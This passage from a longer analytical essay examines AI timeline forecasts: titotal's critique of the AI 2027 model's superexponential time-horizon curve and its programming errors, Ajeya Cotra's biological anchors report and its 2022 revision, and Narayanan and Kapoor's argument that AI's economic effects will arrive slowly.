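The exponent is negative, because the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative. As *t* approaches *T*0/*a*, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero and the horizon grows without limit. Each doubling is shorter than the last by the same fraction, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

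In the model, *H*0 was 15 minutes, *T*0 was 4.5 months and *a* was 10%. The table compares the resulting curve with a plain exponential that has the same starting point and first doubling. Neither column includes the research speed-up.

| Time since the start | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
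| 3 years | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 3.75 years | 256 hours | infinite |

The curves are almost the same after a year, but after three years one gives a horizon of less than two working weeks and the other gives about five years of full-time work.

Two forecasters who use a curve this steep will give similar dates even if they disagree widely about what a superhuman coder must be able to do. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurković's threshold of a month and a half is about 250 hours and Lifland's threshold of ten years is 20,000, or 80 times as long. The exponential curve reaches the two thresholds about 28 months apart, while the superexponential curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months, only eight months apart.

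The starting horizon does not appear in *T*0/*a*, so, as titotal pointed out, a model with a horizon of one nanosecond would become infinitely capable on the same day as a model with a horizon of 15 minutes. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting value in the simulation to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

The AI Futures Project replied that nobody should change only the starting horizon. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI would also take much longer to double its horizon, so the whole curve would shift later. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the experiment had exposed a fault and suggested that the acceleration should not begin until horizons reach at least a few minutes.

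The reply deals with the nanosecond example, but the date of infinity still depends on only two numbers. The forecasters gave *T*0 an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts infinity between about two and seven and a half years after the start. They gave no range for *a*. A value of 5% would have doubled the wait to seven and a half years, and 15% would have cut it to two and a half. titotal found it "crazy" to fix such an influential number without explaining the choice. Mowshowitz agreed that the inputs should have been more uncertain, but added that this makes both earlier and later dates more likely. Lifland's updated model, published on the website in June 2025, included a range for *a*.

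### Checking the model against the past

Backcasting tests a forecasting model by running it backwards and comparing the results with what happened. The model's research speed-up failed this test when titotal tried it. The multiplier fell below 1 in earlier years, which would mean that AI had been slowing researchers down. By titotal's calculation, the curve also implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurković himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

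The group traced this to a programming error. Lifland had meant to scale up only the gain from AI, the part of the multiplier above 1. That gain would grow from 0.1 to 7.5, so the multiplier would be about 1.9 at the halfway point instead of 3.1. It also could never fall below 1 in the past. The error made the speed-up too strong for most of the forecast period.

It had also spoiled the backcast of the time horizons. In titotal's plots, the superexponential curve with the speed-up did not match METR's earlier measurements at all, and the exponential matched them only loosely. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted them much better and the exponential fitted worse. The group admitted the good fit was luck, because it had not run a backcast before publishing.

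Mowshowitz thought titotal was asking too much here. He argued that the acceleration is supposed to happen in the future, so there is no reason to expect its curve to match the past. That would be a good answer if the model had delayed the acceleration until AI reached some new level of ability. But the original version applied the 10% rule from its first day, with no reason for it to start in April 2025, so titotal could fairly object that the curve didn't match the years just before.

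RE-Bench played a smaller part in the model than its documentation suggested. The group fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and extended it to 1.5, its estimate of the best human performance. Such a curve needs a ceiling, which is almost impossible to estimate before progress has clearly begun to slow. The group assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that values between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. As titotal pointed out, all of those values are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fitted curve had already almost levelled off. Lifland reasonably rejected that fit, since its ceiling was about 0.5 and METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0.

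The simulation used dates entered by the forecasters instead of the fitted curve. The curve gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for reaching the target, while Jurković's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called this a falsehood, believing that the write-up had left out the forecasters' dates. They were in a table that titotal had missed, and titotal apologised and withdrew the word, but still thought readers would assume that the fitted curve fed into the simulation. Lifland defended adjusting a statistical result by judgement, but agreed that the write-up should have stated the adjustment clearly. The group dropped RE-Bench from its next model.

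A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused a similar misunderstanding. It showed a smooth curve rising through METR's measurements towards a superhuman coder, with a caption stating that each doubling gets 15% easier. The model used 10% and had not produced the curve. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. The graph also left out the two earliest models and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared later versions of the graph and cited new results near the curve as weak support for the forecast.

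Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it did not represent them. The group later traced the curve's shape to another programming error. It argued that the error had weakened its own case, because the published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical simulated one, so new results would have looked more impressive beside the real forecast. That may be true, but readers who judged the forecast by how well the curve fitted were judging a curve that the model had not produced.

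### Six curves through the same points

These errors could all be corrected, but 11 data points are too few to show which kind of curve they lie on. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. In one, each doubling was about 8.4% shorter than the last. The other accelerated more gently. They fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first had reached an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

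titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which measurements matter. The table shows when each reaches the two thresholds for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | Reaches Jurković's threshold (1.5 months) | Reaches Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, starting from the 2024–25 pace | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve with the research speed-up and Jurković's middle estimates | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
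| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating curve fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential for 2019–2025 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at about 10 hours | never | never |

None of these is titotal's own forecast. Five of the six still predict a superhuman coder within about ten years, because they assume that current trends continue and that time horizons measure what matters. The table is therefore better evidence against confidence in a 2027 date than against expecting such a coder at all.

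The AI Futures Project said it liked this part of the critique and agreed that many curves fit the data. Mowshowitz also agreed, but objected that forecasters take much more into account than METR's measurements. If so, they have to choose between the curves mostly on the basis of those other considerations.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The original write-up gave several reasons to expect the time horizon to accelerate even without help from AI researchers, including that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this instead implied slower progress. If older models were released longer after training, more time separated them from the newest models than the release dates suggest. The group withdrew the argument. It also agreed that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was weak evidence, since a temporary burst or a lasting change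 to a faster exponential would look the same.

The group now relies on two more general arguments. The first starts from METR's definition of a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite horizon, as METR accepts in its paper. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

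titotal did not accept that horizons should become infinite. A task that would take one person a thousand years is an enormous undertaking, and an AI could be extraordinarily powerful and still fail at some of them. The AI Futures Project replied that this confuses how hard a task is in itself with how an AI compares to people. The AI needs to succeed only at tasks that people can do, and the group's definition allows it more time and computing power for longer ones. It conceded that even a superintelligence might have a very large but finite horizon, though it thought this less likely.

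The other argument is that later doublings in the length of tasks an AI can do should be easier, because longer tasks depend more on general skills. An AI mostly has to pick up many separate pieces of knowledge to go from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, but to go from a thousand years to two thousand it mostly has to get better at planning, dividing up work and noticing its own mistakes. Improving those skills helps with almost every long task. titotal doubted that this applies to language models, which learn from examples, because tutorials for short tasks are far more common than tutorials for long ones. Mowshowitz thought the pattern was clear in people, since anyone who can sustain an effort reliably for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten.

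Both arguments make some acceleration plausible, but neither shows when it would happen. A horizon could double at a constant rate for decades and start doubling faster only near the end. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 rather than, say, 2053. Lifland answered that the method's biggest limitations were perhaps the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and wide disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder must be.

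Lifland tried to make his judgement about the curve's shape less arbitrary by estimating how much harder some increases in task length are than others, without knowing what his answers would imply for the model. He first compared going from one-hour to four-hour tasks with going from one-week to four-week tasks, and his estimates implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. When he compared going from one-week to four-week tasks with going from one-year to four-year tasks, they implied about 30%. He concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. The group's next model, released in December 2025, kept the same kind of curve, with a middle value of 8%. This was more careful than choosing 10% without explanation, but it relies on one programmer's sense of difficulty, and nobody can yet check it against an AI that does year-long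 tasks.

Since April 2025, Lifland has become more confident that growth will be faster than exponential, and now gives this a probability of about 90%, but he is less confident that the acceleration will come soon. He also considers a wide range of strengths for it, some too weak to make much practical difference. The new model measures growth against effective compute instead of calendar time, because spending on chips and researchers cannot keep rising at its present pace. Its forecasts still depend heavily on the shape of the curve. When Vasco Grilo, a commenter on the EA Forum, set the model to plain exponential growth in effective compute, its date for automated coding moved to 2042.

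### How much the corrections changed

The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for the mistakes they found. The only direct fix from titotal's critique corrected the error in the research speed-up, which delayed the median under time-horizon extension by about nine months. All the changes the two critics prompted, plus a few small ones of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

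The group called such revisions normal in a young field and pointed out that 30% is still a substantial probability. Mowshowitz likewise thought that the criticisms affected the date but didn't overturn the basic findings. But the model was meant to forecast the date, and the corrections roughly doubled the median wait from April 2025, from 28 months to 55. The 30% also depends on the disputed curve. Lifland wrote in June 2025, about his updated model, that anyone very confident there was no built-in acceleration should consider a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, though still above 10%.

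### What the horizons did next

METR's newer measurements show rapid growth in time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used a revised set of tasks and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 60 minutes. METR puts the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year after Sonnet, at about 12 hours. The comparison is approximate because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

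Twelvefold growth in a year, roughly, is much faster than METR's old seven-month doubling trend, which would have given a little over threefold. It is also faster than either of the model's main curves without the research speed-up. The exponential gives about sixfold growth in its first year and the superexponential nearly eightfold. If AI had made overall progress 15% faster during that year, the figures would be about eightfold and elevenfold. However, the model uses the 80% horizon, which seems to have grown more slowly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, or grows about sevenfold a year, which is between the model's two curves without the speed-up.

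In January 2026 titotal wrote on the EA Forum that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year and the superexponential prediction had not. This is defensible as a claim about the shape of the curve, because a fast exponential fits the new results without further acceleration. But the old seven-month trend did not hold up. *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Either an accelerating curve or a single change to a faster exponential around 2024 would produce that pattern.

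The fastest curves in titotal's table have fared worse. On two of them, one of which uses the model's own middle estimates, AI reaches Jurković's threshold of a month and a half by mid-2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put it at 16 hours or more, and that is for a 50% success rate. In the August 2026 interview, Lifland still treated the full automation of coding as a future event. This counts against the most aggressive version of the model, but the full simulation also allowed for much later dates.

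The next few doublings should be more informative but difficult to measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Filan also described the tasks as close to saturated when the best measured horizon was about 14 hours. In October 2026, eighteen months after the start, the model's exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours and its superexponential curve gives about 7, a difference that is easy to miss because each measurement is so uncertain. By April 2027 the curves give 10 and 38 hours. That difference would be easy to see, but METR would need longer tasks to measure the higher figure.

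### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal, a physicist by training, thought the technical faults mattered because people had changed their lives in response to *AI 2027*. In titotal's view, a model needs either strong theoretical support or a good record against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative, arguing that precise dates would only encourage overconfidence, and advised people to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI.

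Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they knew of no better model and challenged others to build one. Publishing their model had shown readers where the group's dates came from and let titotal find the errors. The AI Futures Project later added that people cannot avoid acting on some view of the future. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. A 10% chance that AGI arrives before graduation might not change the decision, but a person who ignores the question is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. He thinks a rough model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. Mowshowitz agreed and thought it unreasonable to expect a physicist's precision from a forecast about technology and people.

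Readers on the EA Forum disagreed about whether this answered the objection. Ben West asked which less flawed model titotal would use instead. Gregory Lewis replied that anyone who wants to use models should consult a wide range of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give this one very little weight. Another commenter, JWS, denied that a poor model is always better than none, and gave two examples from economics. Paul Samuelson repeatedly forecast that Soviet output would overtake America's, and in the 2010s supporters of austerity relied on *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that became much less convincing once other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error.

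JWS's examples show that a quantified forecast can do harm when people trust it more than it deserves, but not that intuition would have done better. People who reject the *AI 2027* model can also use a simpler model instead of intuition. METR's exponential needs only a doubling time and a threshold. With the two doubling times and two thresholds in titotal's table, it gives dates from 2027 to 2035, and anyone can see how those inputs produce the range. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who commented on the critique, had built a forecast on METR's paper with a median of 2030 and a probability of less than 10% for 2027. He thought it avoided many of titotal's objections, though it also allowed for too little uncertainty about the type of curve.

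The *AI 2027* model's additions to such a calculation need justification. Some address real problems, since a superhuman coder must do work that METR's tasks do not cover, and AI probably will speed up research to some degree. But for each addition the forecasters had to estimate another number by judgement, and the combined effect was difficult to check. The error in the speed-up went unnoticed until an outsider ran the model backwards.

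It also went unnoticed while *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that forecasts of AI catastrophe need formal peer review. Mowshowitz answered that titotal's critique was the peer review, and that the traditional kind is broken. A reader of his blog pointed out that journals review a paper before publication, while most people who will ever read *AI 2027* read it before the corrections.

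The two sides disagree less in practice than their language suggests. Lifland wrote that he basically agreed with the advice about uncertainty, at least on one reading, and that people should mostly avoid actions that would turn out badly if AGI came late. He added that such advice is hard to follow without some idea of how likely different dates are, and that titotal had never given a probability for AGI by 2030. A rough estimate is enough for precautions that make sense at both 10% and 50%, but it is much less useful for a choice that depends on which figure is right. For example, someone who would give up a degree at a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, but not at 30%, would have done so because of errors that the group later corrected.

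## Using the brain and evolution to date the arrival of AI

The *AI 2027* model starts from measurements of what AI can do. Few such measurements existed in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She instead estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). She based her estimates on the human brain, because it is the only known example of general intelligence, and on the evolution that produced it. She then asked when someone could afford that much computation. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), called her forecast the one he found most informative on the subject, though he said its many assumptions made it less reliable.

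### From the brain to a date

Cotra measures computation in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. She estimated how many it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train a "transformative model", a single system whose many copies would amount to transformative AI.

Two of Cotra's anchors are direct counts of operations. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, or about a billion seconds. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, only about three times as many as were used to train GPT-3. She raised this to a median of about 10²⁸, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor is all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons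 evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

The other anchors start from the brain's speed and use a formula for the cost of training:

Training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs in a subjective second, the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred her estimate of *F* on 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. The number of data points required is *K* × *P*^*α*, where *K* and *α* come from evidence on how the need for data grows with the size of a network. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of work needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or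 worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but could take months for one learning to manage a long project.

To estimate *P*, Cotra noted that typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input, and would need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second to match human speed. A model with an *F* of 10¹⁶ would therefore have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. A commenter on her later work put the data this would require at about 22 trillion points. With a horizon of eight hours, or about 30,000 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³³ operations.

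Cotra was least sure about *H*, which she thought could be anything from one second to several years, so she split the neural-network anchor into three. The genome anchor uses the same formula with long horizons, but assumes as many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarises the anchors' sizes and weights.

| Anchor | Median operations | Weight |
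|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 35% together with the longest horizon |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 35% together with the shortest horizon |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

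She then projected how much computation a developer could afford. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also limited how far prices could fall and how much algorithms could improve.

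A simplified calculation with the middle anchor shows how these assumptions produce a date. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so it would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, and $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. If algorithms were also four times as efficient, that would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 methods. The anchor is about 19 million times larger. Together, the three trends multiply the effective computation available to a developer by about 2.5 a year, or by ten every two and a half years, so they close the gap around 2044. The limits on spending and progress make the date later.

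Her full model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, and she rounded her median to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the LessWrong post where she shared the report, she warned that many of the inputs were unsettled and asked readers not to circulate the report's graphs widely.

### The revision of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* brought her median forward to 2040. She gave a 15% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2050, and raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

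Her most important reason was that she had lowered the threshold for what the AI had to do. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. If people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made them ten times as fast would reduce that to one year. AI research also seemed easier for a model to learn from short tasks with quick feedback, which made the anchors that required less computation more plausible. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this moved the date in the simplified calculation about two and a half years earlier.

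Cotra acknowledged possible biases in her judgement. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to change too little. On the other side, most of her friends believed in short timelines, and she kept hearing that hers were too long, although almost everyone outside her circle would have said they were too short.

### Does the brain say anything about the cost of AI?

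Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), arguing that the amount of computation a brain or evolution used does not show how much a different design will need. He argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can have insights, and that a single good idea may drastically change the computation required. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's computing power to date human-level AI to about 2010. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new methods that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. He did not claim to know the date, but he guessed that hers were too late.

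Karnofsky replied that much of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make. The report estimates when training one enormous model by brute force would be enough, without predicting that developers will do it that way. A better idea would only bring the date forward. On this reading, the report gives a rough latest date, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's objection.

That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not justify the median. Cotra wrote in 2022 that the model's results had been close to her overall view, so in practice she had used them as more than an outer limit. The limit itself may also be too low. Sempere argued in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the environments in which animals lived, and the anchor leaves out that computation.

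In 2022, research on a language model called Chinchilla showed that developers could get better results from the same computation by using smaller models and more data. Cotra's method takes the model's size from the brain, so the finding meant that a model of that size should have more data and would take more computation to train. A more efficient way to reach a given level of performance therefore made the forecast later. One LessWrong reader objected that this was backwards, and that nobody should trust the brain comparison enough to let it outweigh direct evidence of faster progress. This is an example of what Yudkowsky feared, because Cotra's method fixed the model's size, which engineers were free to change.

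### Is intelligence something that computation buys?

Mitchell's objection goes further, since it would apply even if AI resembled the brain. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argues that success at narrow tasks is not progress along a single path to general intelligence. She also rejects the idea that the mind is software that would run on any sufficiently powerful machine. Her example is Carlsmith's estimate that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance. Cotra relied on the same research. Mitchell replies that human intelligence also depends on a body, emotions and a social world, which a count of operations leaves out.

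Part of this criticism does not undermine the report. Its forecast requires a model that can do enough valuable work to transform the world, whether or not that model has a single quantity called intelligence. It also treats computation as only one requirement. The LessWrong reader who praised the framework most warmly compared it to a climate model and pointed out that someone who thinks data is the main obstacle can enter a much larger training requirement and a slower rate of improvement. But if a framework can accommodate any objection this way, its conclusions depend on the numbers people enter, and Mitchell's complaint is that nobody knows how to choose them.

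Cotra put 80% on the claim that a large but not astronomical amount of computation would be enough to produce transformative AI. Progress since 2020 supports her on this point, since larger training runs have kept producing systems that are more capable across many kinds of work. Mitchell can point out that the gains have been uneven. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had seen little evidence of models learning hard new skills as efficiently as people do. She still shortened her timeline, because she had decided that transformative AI could do without this ability, at least at first.

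### Do the weights decide the answer?

The largest anchor is ten trillion times the smallest, and Cotra's combined estimate covers an even wider range, more than 20 factors of ten according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. The weights on the anchors are judgements, and one reader thought 5% was far too low for the lifetime anchor. Spreading most of the probability evenly over the factors of ten between existing models and evolution would have given that anchor about 25%. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft for Open Philanthropy, mainly criticised the report's "ecumenical" approach, as quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

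Cotra published spreadsheets with conservative and aggressive versions of her inputs, and readers could substitute their own. One reader who did got a median of about 2030. Another reader asked what the biology was contributing if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, since people might be choosing inputs that matched their intuitions.

Alexander has defended the anchors on Astral Codex Ten. He introduced many readers to the dispute with *Biological Anchors* in 2022 and returned to it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He argues that the strange anchors hardly matter because the highest and lowest cancel out, so keeping only the middle one barely changes the model's estimates.

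This is true of the median but less reassuring than it sounds, because the anchors cancel only as a result of Cotra placing similar weight on either side of the middle. The choice of horizon also matters a good deal. In the simplified calculation, the short-horizon anchor gives a date of about 2037 and the long-horizon anchor about 2050. Alexander adds that METR's results have ruled out the shortest horizon, since AI can already do tasks that take people a few seconds and has not transformed the world. But METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long training must wait for feedback. A model trained mostly on quick feedback may still learn to do long tasks, as she came to expect in 2022.

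### Which inputs proved wrong

Cotra spent most of her time on the anchors, but her largest identifiable error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Cotra's model and a later one by Davidson with Epoch AI's data and projections. Crox found the forecasts fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but far off on algorithms. Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI put the improvement at 200%, a tripling.

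Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought narrow, well-defined benchmarks would exaggerate progress towards transformative AI. Later research suggested that the AlexNet benchmark instead understated progress, because matching AlexNet was easy by 2019 and algorithms were improving much faster on the hardest tasks. Cotra had written that she knew less about this input than about the other main parts of the model.

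The simplified calculation shows how much the error mattered. With Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted rate, the middle anchor's date moves from 2044 to about 2039. With a tripling every year, it moves to 2032. In Crox's figures, computation also grows 3.6-fold a year, whereas Cotra's assumptions imply a little less than twofold growth a year after 2025. Using both of Crox's rates from 2025 gives a date of about 2030.

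Davidson had extended Cotra's approach in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model replaces the single threshold with a gradual process in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive tasks. Partial automation attracts investment and feeds back into research on chips and algorithms. By Alexander's account, adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The model still used too low a rate of algorithmic progress. When Crox reran it with Epoch AI's numbers, the median fell to 2030. The AI Futures Project, which had borrowed many of Davidson's ideas, likewise told titotal that correcting errors in Davidson's key inputs moves the date from around 2040 to around 2030.

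Some people saw the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model can depend on one or two inputs. He was mainly criticising the Moore's law forecast, but he also warned about the algorithmic one. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for the most important rates of change. As with the fixed 10% in the *AI 2027* model, this made the result look more certain than it was. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now treat as their median.

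Alexander concludes that misjudging one input can ruin an otherwise good model. But Cotra moved her own median ten years earlier for several other reasons, mainly the lower bar for transformative AI. Because the model can produce an earlier date in so many ways, producing the date people now favour is only modest evidence for it. Crox took his growth rates from data, so his version deserves more credit than one adjusted to match that date, but he had no comparable data on how much computation transformative AI will need.

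### If the forecast was too late

The best-known quantitative forecast of the early 2020s, Cotra's biological anchors model, now seems to have predicted AI too late, although critics usually accuse the communities of expecting it too soon. Adopting outside sceptics' assumptions would often have made the error larger. A reviewer quoted in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* thought $1 billion was too high an estimate for the cost of a training run in 2025. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median forecaster expected the most expensive run by 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double only about every eight years.

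Cotra's adjustments also show that caution can introduce error. She raised the lifetime anchor's compute estimate ten-thousandfold and assumed that algorithms would improve at less than half the measured rate. Both changes seemed prudent and made AI look further away. Alexander is right that an unreliable forecast does not justify assuming that nothing unusual will happen, since the forecast could be wrong in either direction.

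However, one late forecast does not show that the communities are free of bias towards early dates. Cotra's was among the more conservative of the detailed forecasts, and in 2021 Kokotajlo was already forecasting 2029. Her median also cannot yet be checked, because transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander calls it twenty years too late because most forecasters now expect AGI sooner, and he notes that the corrected model "matches the current vibes". If those forecasters are wrong and transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, Cotra's revised median will look accurate and Yudkowsky's criticism of her dates will look much weaker.

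Yudkowsky's record on the method is mixed even if AGI comes soon. He reasoned that AI would arrive before 2050 either because existing methods succeeded quickly or because researchers found better ones. So far the first explanation has been closer to the truth, and the new paradigm he expected has not appeared. Alexander thinks it was an important change when models began using more computation to reason through their answers in 2024, but not one large enough to overturn Cotra's approach.

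The anchors will face a more direct test around 2030, when the largest training runs will reach the equivalent of Cotra's middle anchor if they keep growing at the rates in Crox's review. If systems trained with more computation than that still cannot do most AI research, the brain will have been a poor guide to how much computation is needed. If they can, her estimate will have been good enough for its purpose, though she defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, which also depends on how people and institutions use it.

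## From capable systems to a transformed economy

Cotra's biological anchors report estimates when someone could train an AI able to do most valuable work. Transforming the economy also requires people to put that AI to work, so a forecaster who predicts the transformation from the training date must also assume that the delay between them will be short. Critics say the communities' forecasters usually leave out this assumption and treat an advance in AI capabilities as if it were a change in the world.

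Narayanan and Kapoor make this case most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They compare AI to electricity, think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, and do not think progress is about to stall. But they argue that AI's effects will come slowly even if its abilities keep improving fast. Whether a new model is disappointing or impressive therefore neither supports nor refutes their view.

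### Four stages, each with its own speed

The essay adapts a standard theory of how innovations spread. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan illustrated its four stages with examples from software.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Research, and experience that only real use provides |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making a model dependable at a particular job |
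| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn tools and change habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms, changing laws, getting many parties to agree |

The standard example is the electrification of factories. As the economist Brad DeLong recounts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the dynamo dates from the 1870s, but American factories needed nearly half a century to take full advantage of it. An old factory ran all its machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts, and an owner who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the floor to suit the work. That required new buildings, new skills and new ways of running a business.

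Where mistakes are dangerous, safety concerns determine how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues had earlier compiled about fifty uses of algorithms that predict what will happen to individuals, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, although machine learning had advanced far beyond them. One reason for this caution is the record of tools like Epic's sepsis predictor, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

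Safety can also slow the invention of new methods. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. A self-driving car needs experience on real roads, and its makers can move it to harder ones only once it is safe enough, so the same kind of learning loop took more than two decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed analysis of the essay, notes that this implies each round of AI progress would have to wait until people had widely deployed the previous one.

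Benchmarks measure only the methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam gives more weight to knowledge of the law than to the practical skills a lawyer needs. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues questioned a more elaborate demonstration in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after the essay. Google had announced that a team of AI agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither it nor the code, so outsiders could not check how much the agents had copied. The critics still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

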